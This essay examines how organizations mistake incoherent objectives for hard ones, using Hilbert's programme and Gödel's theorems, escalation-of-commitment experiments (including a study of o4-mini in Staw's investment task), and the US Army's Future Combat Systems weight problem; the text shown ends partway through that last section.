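# How Research Organizations Mistake an Incoherent Objective for a Hard One

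## How an incoherent objective differs from a hard one

Some possible outcome would satisfy a hard objective, though nobody yet knows how to achieve it. No outcome could satisfy an incoherent objective, because its requirements conflict or because nobody has said what would count as success. Research organizations pursue both kinds, and the two can look alike for years to the people doing the work, because in both cases deadlines pass, partial results accumulate and staff ask for more time. More time may well help with a hard objective, but it doesn't help with an incoherent one unless somebody changes the objective. Defence ministries, science funders and AI companies have all had to decide which kind they were funding, and people still dispute several of their conclusions.

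An objective is the state of affairs that a programme exists to bring about. A requirement is a condition on the result, such as a weight limit, a budget or a ban on certain methods. Designers can usually trade requirements against each other, for example by accepting a heavier vehicle to get thicker armour, but they may not relax a non-tradable requirement in this way. A success criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that would show that the programme has reached its objective.

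### Four situations

Mathematics supplies the clearest examples because mathematicians write their goals down exactly. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians failed to prove this for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

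Proving the hypothesis was a hard but attainable objective, and the criterion for success was already in place as an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared mathematical library. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof a day after its release, volunteers describe using two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement rather than a similar one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate set of machine checks also found no errors.

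A goal can be just as well defined but aim to prove something false. A polytope is a many-dimensional relative of the polygon, and its facets are its flat outer faces. The distance between two corners is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the polytope's diameter is the largest such distance. Hirsch conjectured that a polytope in *d* dimensions with *n* facets never has a diameter above *n* − *d*. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010, and attention moved to the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the diameter. OpenAI released a disproof of that conjecture too, on 24 November 2026.

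Anyone who set out to prove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture had a clear success criterion and no conflicting requirements, but could not succeed because the conjecture is false. They were hardly foolish to try. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers expected the conjecture to be true before the disproof, others expected it to be false, and most would not bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that Polymath3, an open collaboration of 2010, instead aimed to "prove or disprove" the conjecture, so either answer would have counted as success.

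The disproof also yields an example of jointly unsatisfiable requirements, which an organization can meet one at a time but not all together, under stated assumptions. Linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints, and the allowed solutions form a polyhedron. The simplex method walks along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner. Suppose a customer asks for an algorithm that visits only exact corners and whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The simplex method meets the first requirement and the ellipsoid method meets the second, but no algorithm meets both, because on some polyhedra even the shortest route along the edges takes too many steps.

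To illustrate undefined success, imagine a foundation that pays an institute to "understand creativity". After ten years, the director points to four hundred papers. A critic replies that creativity is as mysterious as ever, and nothing written down at the start can settle the disagreement. The usual remedy is a proxy measure, which stands in for an objective that nobody can measure directly. The number of papers is one example. But a proxy can have a precise success criterion and still not settle whether creativity is any better understood.

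### Hilbert's programme

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert set a goal precise enough that, a decade later, someone could prove its requirements conflict. Set theory had produced paradoxes, and L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl were attacking the usual practice of reasoning about infinite collections as if they were complete. Hilbert wanted to keep ordinary mathematics and answer the critics with methods they already accepted.

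*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026) describes the plan's two steps. Mathematicians would first write mathematics in a formal language, so that a proof becomes a finite list of formulas that follow from axioms by fixed rules. They would then prove that no such list ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1, using only "finitary" means, which do not appeal to a completed infinity. Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs that a person can survey. For example, placing || next to ||| gives the same row as placing ||| next to ||. This restriction could not be traded away, because a consistency proof that relied on the disputed methods would have persuaded nobody who doubted them.

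Hilbert's preferred technique shows why the plan looked feasible. Suppose somebody has a formal proof of 0 = 1. Its suspect ingredients are "epsilon terms". The term ε*x* *A*(*x*) stands for some number with the property *A*, if there is one, and its axiom is that if *A* holds of any number *t*, it holds of ε*x* *A*(*x*). In the simplest case, the proof contains just one such term. Replacing it everywhere by 0 turns each use of the axiom into an arithmetical claim, "if *A*(*t*) then *A*(0)", which anyone can check by calculation. If all of these claims are true, the supposed proof derives a falsehood from truths, which is impossible. If one is false, then *A*(*t*) holds and *A*(0) does not, so some number has the property after all. Replacing the term by the least such number *n* instead makes every one of these claims true, so again there can be no proof of 0 = 1.

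When several terms are nested inside one another, correcting one can make a previously correct line incorrect. The technique therefore needs a further finitary argument that the corrections always end.

Hilbert's circle believed it was close to proving consistency. Wilhelm Ackermann's 1924 proof contained an error. John von Neumann gave a correct proof for a narrower system, without the axiom of induction, and Ackermann then devised a new procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert told the 1928 congress in Bologna that the consistency of number theory was established and that for analysis only "an elementary finiteness theorem" remained. By 1931 von Neumann was complaining, in a letter quoted in Formica's *Von Neumann's Methodology of Science*, that Hilbert called things proven or almost proven when this was "not even approximately the case".

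By then Kurt Gödel had found a problem for the programme. In September 1930 he announced the first incompleteness theorem: any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical sentence unproved. Von Neumann was in the audience and within weeks had derived the second incompleteness theorem, which Gödel had also found independently. Gödel had shown how to code formal proofs as numbers, so a formula of arithmetic, Con(*T*), can express the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in a system *T*. By the second theorem, a consistent *T* with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(*T*). It takes four steps to show what this means for Hilbert's goal.

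1. Suppose that there is a finitary proof that *T* is consistent.
2. *T* is rich enough to express any finitary argument, so somebody could rewrite the proof inside *T*.
3. The rewritten version would be a proof of Con(*T*) in *T*.
4. By the second theorem, a consistent *T* contains no such proof.

So if the second and third steps hold, "prove that arithmetic is consistent" and "use only finitary means" cannot both be satisfied. On 29 November 1930 von Neumann wrote to Gödel that the foundational question was "solved negatively". Shortly afterwards he found a counterexample to Ackermann's newer procedure, which had prompted the optimism at Bologna.

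The second step is not a theorem, though. Gödel's 1931 paper left room for finitary methods that no existing system could express, and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays wrote in January 1931 that the premise was "in no way" settled. Both could hold this view because Hilbert had given only examples of finitary reasoning, never a general definition. That missing definition in an otherwise exact objective kept the original hope alive for about three years. By around 1934, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepted that the finitary methods then in use fit inside Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

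Philosophers still disagree about what counts as finitary reasoning. Charles Parsons excludes exponentiation, William Tait identifies finitary reasoning with a modest system called primitive recursive arithmetic, and Georg Kreisel includes everything that PA can prove. The conflict remains on all three readings, because finitary reasoning stays within PA on each of them and PA does not prove Con(PA).

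### Three responses to a proof of conflict

People can respond to a proof that their requirements conflict by abandoning the goal, weakening a requirement, or, if they don't accept the proof, rejecting one of its assumptions, and logicians have done all three.

Von Neumann abandoned Hilbert's programme, which his essay *The Mathematician* (1947) calls "essentially hopeless." The essay describes how most mathematicians kept using classical mathematics anyway, since it was elegant and useful and stood on at least as sound a footing as the existence of the electron. Giving up was easy because hardly anybody's daily work depended on the missing consistency proof. It may also have helped that consistency had been something of a proxy from the start. Weyl had asked in 1925 why the consistency of a formal system should give anyone a reason to believe the mathematics it encodes.

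Gerhard Gentzen weakened a requirement and proved the consistency of PA in 1936. His proof simplifies any given derivation step by step. Each derivation has a label from an ordering that extends beyond the ordinary whole numbers, and each step lowers the label. If no sequence of labels can descend forever, the simplification must stop, and it stops at a derivation that plainly contains no contradiction. This assumption about the labels is called induction up to ε₀, and PA cannot prove it. Gentzen thought it "indisputable". Zach records in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that Ackermann used it to finally produce a correct version of the substitution proof in 1940.

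Gödel showed that no system weaker than PA can prove PA consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points to the common mistake of believing that only a stronger system can. A system can also be stronger than PA in one respect and weaker in others, and Gentzen's assumptions fit into a system of this kind.

Other logicians kept the strict methods but narrowed the scope. In their "reverse mathematics", Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson study how much of classical mathematics reduces to finitary reasoning, given that not all of it does. A good deal does. The textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) says Hilbert's goal was realized "to an astonishing extent", because so much mathematics fits into theories no stronger than PA. That is an achievement, but it answers a smaller question than Hilbert's. Someone who distrusts the infinite may also distrust induction up to ε₀.

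A minority rejects an assumption, usually the third step. Hilbert denied in 1934 that Gödel had refuted his programme, and the logician Sergei Artemov now makes a technical case for that denial. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov treats consistency as an endless series of claims ("derivation 0 is free of contradiction", "derivation 1 is free of contradiction", and so on) rather than the single formula Con(PA). Each derivation uses only finitely many axioms, and PA can prove any finite set of its own axioms consistent. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any derivation and returns a proof in PA that the derivation is free of contradiction. He then proves, also in PA, that the procedure always works. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because Con(PA) never appears. A follow-up paper, *Consistency formula is strictly stronger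 in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), concludes that logicians cancelled Hilbert's programme prematurely.

The weak point is that the procedure returns a proof *in PA*, which a person who doubts PA has no reason to trust. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* notes that, in general, a theory's proof of its own consistency would not gain us much anyway. An older defence, by Michael Detlefsen, has a similar problem. It replaces Gödel's formula with others that do have proofs, but these rest on unusual notions of provability that Hilbert would probably not have accepted. Saul Kripke has argued, on grounds separate from Gödel's theorem, that the substitution method could never have worked within PA. Rejecting an assumption is legitimate, but the goal that remains should still be the one people wanted, and Artemov's version of Hilbert's goal seems to preserve little of what they wanted.

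### Incoherent relative to what?

Each of these responses changes something that the proof of conflict had held fixed. The simplex method is a more practical example. Huiberts writes that hope for a polynomial-time simplex method is dead "IF" the algorithm visits only exact corners. Working software doesn't follow that restriction. Among other tricks, it changes the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time. The goal is therefore impossible for a customer who insists on exact corners, but not for one who only wants good solutions quickly.

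In engineering, the fixed background is often current technology. Suppose a drone must stay in the air for a week, weigh under a kilogram and run on batteries alone, but no existing battery stores enough energy for its weight. These requirements conflict given today's batteries, though perhaps not given those of 2040. An engineer may call the project hard because she is counting on a better battery, while an auditor calls it incoherent because he is holding the delivery date fixed, and the two may agree on every fact. Much of the dispute over the US Army's Future Combat Systems, which called for armoured vehicles light enough to be flown to a war, is of this kind.

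A claim that an objective is incoherent is incomplete unless it specifies what is held fixed. The possible constraints include, in order, the laws of logic, the laws of physics, the available materials, the budget and the deadline. The later in this list the constraint that creates the conflict, the more easily money or time can remove it. No amount of funding would have let Hilbert get around Gödel's theorem. A drone programme whose requirements conflict because of the limits of current batteries can fund battery research, though its managers can then ask whether it has become a battery programme.

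### Judging without a proof

Hilbert's circle was lucky to get a proof that its requirements conflicted about a decade after the programme began. Gödel could prove this because Hilbert had stated most of the requirements in mathematical terms. A ministry or a company states its requirements in ordinary language. When someone points out a conflict, people can give words like "survivable", "affordable" and "safe" a milder meaning, so no argument is quite conclusive. Arguments that nobody can reliably control a very capable AI system face the same difficulty, because they depend heavily on what "control" means.

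That leaves indirect signs, and the mathematical cases show that the obvious ones are unreliable. A long record of failure is weak evidence that an objective is incoherent, since the Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years and was true. Expert opinion may be split, as it was over the polynomial Hirsch conjecture until the week of its disproof. Insiders' confidence is also weak evidence, since two years before Gödel's announcement, Hilbert reported that only one lemma remained.

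Repairs that keep undoing one another can occur even when an objective is coherent, though they look like the most telling sign of incoherence. In the substitution method, each correction could spoil an earlier one, and an observer in 1928 might reasonably have taken this as a sign that the requirements conflicted. But Ackermann proved in 1940 that, for arithmetic, a suitable schedule of corrections always ends. The conflict lay in the demand for a finitary proof that the corrections end, and nobody could have seen that by watching the corrections.

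## What the escalation-of-commitment experiments show

Insiders' confidence is a poor guide to whether an objective is coherent, and one reason may be that they have a stake in the answer. The people who judge a programme are often the ones who proposed it, asked for the money and told everyone it would work. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people in this position respond to bad results. They use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing or increasing an investment after evidence that it is failing. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. In standard economic reasoning, it should not influence what to do next, because it is the same whichever option one picks.

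### Staw's investment task

Most later work copies or argues with the experiment in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw gave 240 business students at the University of Illinois the role of a financial executive at a company with falling profits and two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. One division was to get $10 million for research and development. The students then saw five more years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

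Staw varied who made the first investment and how it turned out. Some students made it themselves, while others read that a different executive had made it. For some students, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest the results were reversed. Staw compared how much of the $20 million each of the four resulting groups gave to the division that had received the first investment.

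Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from those who had seen their choice succeed. Students who had inherited the choice gave an average of about $9 million after bad results and $8 million after good ones.

Among the students who saw bad results, those who had inherited the first choice gave the division roughly $4 million less than those who had made it themselves. There can be good reasons to give a struggling division more money, for instance that it needs the research to catch up, but both groups saw the same figures and could have acted on the same reasons. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification. Putting in more money let the students who had made the first choice go on believing that it had been sound. The procedure encouraged a sense of ownership, since these students also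 wrote a brief justification of their choice and put their names on each page of the case materials.

Another explanation is that the students liked the division they had picked. A student who chose consumer products presumably thought it the better investment before seeing any results, and may still have thought so after five bad years. A student who inherited the choice might have disagreed with it from the start. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists preference for the original option and personal responsibility as separate causes of escalation, but Staw's design varies them together.

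### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, focused on the spending itself. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that conventional radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a plane that radar also couldn't detect and that was much faster and far more economical. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. Other students read a version in which the rival's plane was also already on sale, but the company had spent nothing and an employee was suggesting that it use its last $1 million of research funds to build such a plane.

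| Version of the question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| You are president, project 90% complete | 41 | 7 |
| You are president, nothing spent, $1 million to build | 10 | 50 |
| You are president, nothing spent, $10 million to build | 10 | 50 |
| "Acme Airlines" decides, project 90% complete | 37 | 21 |
| "Acme Airlines" decides, nothing spent, $1 million to build | 2 | 35 |

About 85% wanted to finish the plane, but only 17% wanted to start it. Students who judged the decision of an outside company, Acme, were less likely to favor finishing, but most still did. Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% when the project was nearly complete and 34% when it had not begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate made people willing to continue or whether people raised the estimate to fit a decision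 they had made.

Arkes and Blumer used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, to explain why past spending influences later decisions. The theory holds that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler had applied it to a person deciding whether to go to a game in a snowstorm. Let *v* be the value the person attaches to an outcome, *g* the enjoyment of the game, *c* the misery of the storm and *p* the price of the ticket.

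1. Suppose that someone with a free ticket is exactly indifferent about going, so *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*c*) = 0.
2. For someone who paid *p*, going is worth *v*(*g*) + *v*(−(*c* + *p*)), and staying at home is worth *v*(−*p*).
3. Since losses hurt less and less as they add up, the combined loss *v*(−(*c* + *p*)) is less bad than the two separate losses *v*(−*c*) + *v*(−*p*).
4. Going is therefore worth more than *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*c*) + *v*(−*p*). By the first step this sum equals *v*(−*p*), the value of staying at home, so the person who paid goes out into the snow.

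A manager whose project has already lost a lot is in a similar position. Losing a little more would hardly feel worse, while a recovery would feel like a large gain.

Arkes and Blumer thought the underlying motive was a wish not to look wasteful, and they tested this with a plainly good offer. In their scenario, a bankrupt competitor offers a printing company a computerized press for $10,000, which would work 50% faster than the company's current press at about half the cost. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students accepted the offer, but only 43 of 81 accepted when it had just spent that money on a press of its own. Some of those who refused wrote that the company already had a good, new, expensive press. So past spending can also lead people to turn down a better alternative when accepting it would make the last purchase look like a mistake.

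Some of the other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. In one question, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But in a version where a radio station was giving away either trip as a prize, 44 of 86 also chose the $100 trip, though they had paid for neither. Perhaps people take a high price as a sign of quality, whatever they expected beforehand. When a later experiment repeated the original question, only about a third of 181 students chose the $100 trip.

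The aeroplane question has a different weakness. A company that has spent $10 million is also 90% of the way to a finished plane, so we can't tell from the answers whether people continued because of the money already spent or because the plane was nearly finished. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) point out in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that Howard Garland, Donald Conlon and others later argued that researchers had often confused the two. Being close to completion can be a good reason to continue, because less remains to be paid for the same result. Arkes and Blumer's control, the version with $10 million to build, doesn't remove the problem. It makes the finished planes equally expensive, but one group has to pay $1 million to get a $10 million plane while the other has to pay the full $10 million. Someone who ignored past spending could still prefer the first deal.

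A field experiment with theatre tickets avoids this difficulty, since a theatregoer has nothing to complete. Arkes and Blumer randomly charged people buying season tickets at Ohio University either the full $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. This is some evidence that money spent matters by itself, though the sample was only 54 people and the groups no longer differed significantly over the last five plays.

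### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Staw's finding about responsibility has had mixed support from early on. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which participants were responsible for a failing choice and saw no escalation. Participants with some personality traits cut the failing division's share, and the others split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation but that it can occur without either.

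*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reports the clearest failure to replicate Staw's result. The study gave a translation of Staw's scenario to 425 people in Poland and kept the 365 who had neither rushed through it nor taken far too long. Participants gave more money to whichever division had done well, whether or not they had made the first choice themselves. The test for Staw's pattern, in which people responsible for a failure give it extra money, was far from significant (*p* = 0.70). Boredom doesn't seem to explain this, since only 40 people took the lazy option of an even split and the results were nearly identical without them.

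Staw's students gave more after bad results than after good ones, whereas the Polish participants in Białek and colleagues' study gave less. Białek and colleagues describe this effect as consistent with Staw's, so the failure to replicate is somewhat worse than their paper suggests.

The Polish version of the experiment left out the written justification because Staw's hypothesis doesn't mention it and because writing something down also improves memory for it. If people escalate mainly to defend a position they have argued for, this omission could remove the effect. Research directors have usually argued for their programmes at great length, in proposals, talks and budget hearings, so Staw's version is closer to their situation.

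Other results are less clear-cut. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the Polish study as failed and a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. That paper tested one of several remedies for escalation, passing responsibility to somebody else. Białek and colleagues mention further attempts, including one that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, one that found none in marketing, and one in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. The most recent test, the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found "partial support" for Staw.

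### Which causes hold up

The evidence on past spending is stronger. Roth and colleagues combined 100 samples from research published between 1976 and 2013, each comparing people who had spent more money with people who had spent less or nothing. They measured each effect as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The overall average was 0.50, which researchers usually call a moderate effect. For decisions about whether to put more money into an unfinished project, the average over 62 samples was 0.44, which means the typical person who had spent more was more inclined to continue than about two thirds of those who had spent less or nothing. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 unpublished samples with no effect to lower the overall average to 0.2.

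There are two reasons for caution about that 0.44. The samples differed from one another by far more than chance would produce, so the average combines cases with a large effect and cases with none. Many studies of unfinished projects also measured a net effect, which mixes the effect of the money spent with other influences such as nearness to completion. The figure supports the claim that people favour a project they are already partway through, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to the money.

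The evidence for the effect also looks weaker when something real is at stake. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a task that measured their actual behaviour. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in Zambia that sold a water purifier at different prices and found no sign that households who had paid more used it more. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to leave it. But bidders in penny auctions, who must pay their last bid even if they lose, do seem to keep bidding because of what they have already spent. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments on responsibility, which was Staw's subject, have had real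 consequences.

Being part-way through a costly project is thus the best-supported cause of escalation. Personal responsibility is a plausible cause, but its effect appears in only some experiments. There are others, and Roth and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues for the view that sunk costs are only one driver among several. Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and they did no better than psychology students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues found no reliable benefit from economic training either.

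### Escalation can pay the person who does it

Most of these experiments treat escalation as a mistake that someone makes alone, but outside the laboratory other people are watching and may reward it. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers in three domains. After an earlier investment, participants rated those who invested more as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment the pattern reversed, so participants were not simply impressed by spending. The preference persisted when real money was at stake, and it seemed to arise because participants saw those who kept investing as more competent.

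Observers may take persistence as a sign that someone keeps commitments, which is reasonable to want in a colleague or business partner. But their approval also rewards a manager for continuing a project that should end.

A manager who knows that a project is failing, and who has no emotional need to justify the past, may therefore still benefit personally from asking for another year, because the organization pays for it and the manager keeps a reputation for steadiness. Training managers to ignore sunk costs would not prevent this, since they would be responding to a future benefit rather than a past expense.

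Reputation may also help explain the uneven replications. Staw's students put their names and reasons on paper, whereas the Polish participants moved a slider in an online survey with no audience to impress. Nobody has tested this explanation, and other differences between the studies could account for the uneven results.

### A language model in Staw's task

AI companies increasingly use language models to do parts of their research, so it matters whether the models also escalate. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The first 2,000 followed Staw's design closely. Instead of using names on the pages, the prompts for the responsible condition warned that senior management was watching and that the executive's job depended on sound judgement.

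| First investment and its result | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad result | about $13 million | $4.65 million |
| Own choice, good result | about $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Inherited choice, bad result | about $9 million | $5.18 million |
| Inherited choice, good result | about $8 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money towards whichever division was doing better. It gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one it had inherited, the reverse of Staw's result. The warning about the job may have contributed, since it suggests that somebody will punish a bad investment. In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president and endorsed none of the 500 plans to reinvest in a failing division. But it also endorsed only 63 of 500 plans to move money out of one, according to the paper's figures, so its rejection of every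 reinvestment plan doesn't clearly show good judgement.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. Barkett and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the pair had chosen a division that was now failing, and the two copies exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. When the prompts described them as equal partners, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one was a vice-president with sole authority and the other an assistant, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%).

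The 99.2% figure is somewhat suspect because the paper's spending averages are inconsistent. The paper lists the average share of money that went to consumer products as 0.462 for the hierarchy, 0.992 for the equal partners and 0.487 for all trials, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would come to about 0.73 overall. Someone seems to have copied the escalation rates into the wrong column. That would leave the main result intact, but the error makes it harder to check what the pairs did. A lone model also decided without any preceding conversation, so the comparison with Staw's task changes the length of the exchange as well as the number of participants. The comparison between equals and a hierarchy doesn't have this problem, because both had three rounds.

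In the final 2,000 trials, the prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to the division, feared losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97% of trials. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation under pressure. But the experiment had no comparison group without the pressures. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to prop up the division, apart from any attachment to the past, so the result is closer to Umphres's than to Staw's.

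These results come from a single model from 2025, and companies now use far more capable ones. Barkett and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to later generations. Their more durable point is that a company that tested the model only on its own would have concluded that it hardly escalates, and would have missed how it behaved in pairs.

### Clear goals and doubtful prospects

The goal makes sense in all of these tasks. Staw's students were trying to increase a company's earnings, and the airline president wanted a plane that would sell. The participants knew what a good result would look like, and the experimenter gave them bad news that was hard to miss, such as five years of losses or a rival with a better product. Only the chance of success was in doubt. In a research programme, objectives like these would be classed as hard or as no longer worth pursuing.

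The usual definition of escalation has the same restriction. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* defines it as putting resources into an endeavour "that one knows is failing". An organization with an incoherent objective may not know it is failing. Hilbert's circle thought in 1928 that it had nearly succeeded, so it saw no failure to react to. When success is undefined, evidence of failure may never appear. The foundation that pays for an understanding of creativity receives a longer list of papers every year, and nothing on the list corresponds to Staw's five years of losses.

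*The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* compares people who set their own goal with people who inherit one. Those who set their own invested more time. The comparison does not address whether any outcome could satisfy the goal.

An experiment on incoherent objectives would need a different design. Participants might fund a team that has to build a battery to two specifications, and receive technical notes from which a careful reader could work out that no battery meets both. The experimenter would give them encouraging progress reports on each specification separately, and record who noticed the conflict and how much they had spent by then. Participants could miss the conflict without being attached to their past decisions, simply because they never compared the two specifications.

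The existing experiments are more useful for predicting what happens once someone notices the conflict. An executive who hears that two requirements conflict has much the same reasons to resist the news as one who hears that a division is losing money, including the sums already spent and the colleagues who admire persistence. A research director can also often escape the conflict by deciding that one of the requirements had always meant something slightly different, whereas Staw's students could not change what counted as earnings.

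## The US Army's Future Combat Systems

Between 1999 and 2009 the US Army spent about $14 billion trying to develop armoured vehicles that would protect their crews as well as a tank but be light enough to fly into a war zone on a medium-sized transport aircraft. Future Combat Systems was the largest acquisition programme the Army had ever planned, and it ended before any brigade received the full set of equipment. As the designs grew heavier, the Army kept its weight limit but let engineers exclude more and more from the calculated weight.

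The Army commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organization, to write a post-mortem of the programme, *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012). RAND studied internal documents and interviewed officials and engineers who had worked on the programme.

### From a speech to a requirement

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Army could send only a lightly armoured force quickly, and it took six months to build up the rest. In 1999 it sent no units into combat during the 78-day air campaign over Yugoslavia. General Eric Shinseki became the Army's Chief of Staff that June, less than two weeks after the campaign ended. In a speech on 12 October, he said that heavy divisions were too hard to move and that light ones lacked staying power. He said the future Army would put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days. Several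 former officials told RAND that nobody had checked whether 96 hours was achievable.

Shinseki wanted vehicles that could "fit a C-130-like profile". The C-130 Hercules is a propeller-driven transport aircraft that carries about 20 tons and can land on short, unpaved airstrips where larger jets can't.

The plan grew into 18 systems joined by a wireless network. Eight were manned vehicles, including a tank-like gun vehicle, a troop carrier, and a mobile howitzer. The others included drones, ground robots, missile launchers, and sensors that soldiers would leave on the battlefield. The Army intended to equip 15 brigades with them.

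The Army ran the early work with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and expected to start full development in 2006. In September 2001 it brought that date forward to 2003. In March 2002 a team from Boeing and SAIC won the contract to manage the work. The programme passed its review for full development in May 2003, with an estimated cost of $77.8 billion and a first operational unit due in December 2010. In 2004 the Army restored systems it had deferred and promised early deliveries to the existing force. The estimate rose to $120.2 billion in 2003 dollars, and the first unit slipped to December 2014.

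That expansion may not have been escalation of commitment, although it looks like it because every vehicle design was already over the weight limit. The Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and wanted useful equipment sooner, a reason unrelated to defending past spending.

### Armour for information

An M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, partly because its designers assumed that enemy fire would hit it. Army planners thought their new vehicles could avoid most hits. Drones and sensors would find the enemy, the network would pass the information to every vehicle, and the brigade would destroy its opponents from a distance before they could fire. The Army called this "see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively". The planners expected that a vehicle of under 20 tons would then survive as well as an Abrams.

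This works only as long as the brigade sees the enemy first. When Army and industry teams modelled trading armour for information, they found that the network would always fail in some situations. A crew caught in one of them would need armour against everything from 30 mm cannon fire to anti-tank mines. The officers writing the requirements therefore asked for more armour, which pushed the designs well over 19 tons. Their caution was reasonable, but it meant the vehicles had to carry the protection that the network was supposed to replace.

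In its Operational and Organizational Plan, which described how the brigade would fight, the Army accepted that commanders would have to act under uncertainty. RAND considers it unfair to say, as critics often did, that the Army was counting on perfect intelligence. But the same plan called for a live picture of the battlefield with "no appreciable difference" from reality.

In comments attached to the 2005 version of the requirements, the Defense Intelligence Agency's reviewer objected that the Army still seemed to assume that a force able to find and identify conventional mechanized units could also find insurgents hiding among civilians. The reviewer wrote that relying on information in this way created an "insatiable and unrealistic requirement" for real-time knowledge of people's identities, capabilities and intentions. The battle laboratory at Fort Knox that managed the requirements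 replied that the review covered only the key performance parameters, the handful of top-level requirements. It added that the document did not assume the brigade would detect every threat.

The second part of that reply amounts to conceding the objection, because if some attackers will go undetected, the vehicles need enough armour to survive an attack, and the weight limit did not allow it. RAND concluded from Iraq and Afghanistan that no level of tactical intelligence achievable at the time could substitute for physical protection. Meanwhile, the Army scaled back its requirements for combining sensor data, and limited bandwidth slowed the exchange of what remained.

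### The weight calculation

The conflict is easiest to see in the weights. All tons here are US tons of 2,000 pounds.

| | Pounds | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| Official limit for a vehicle in flight | 38,000 | 19 |
| Maximum load for an armoured C-130E/H making an assault landing | 36,000 | 18 |
| Maximum load for that landing with reserve fuel | 34,000 | 17 |
| Contractors' lightest estimate in April 2003, partly disassembled | 45,000 | 22.5 |
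| A 19-ton vehicle after 25% growth | 47,500 | 23.75 |

An assault landing puts extra stress on the airframe, which reduces the load the aircraft can carry. Aircraft on combat missions also normally carry armour and reserve fuel, so the realistic maximum load is 34,000 pounds. A vehicle at the Army's 38,000-pound limit would be 4,000 pounds too heavy.

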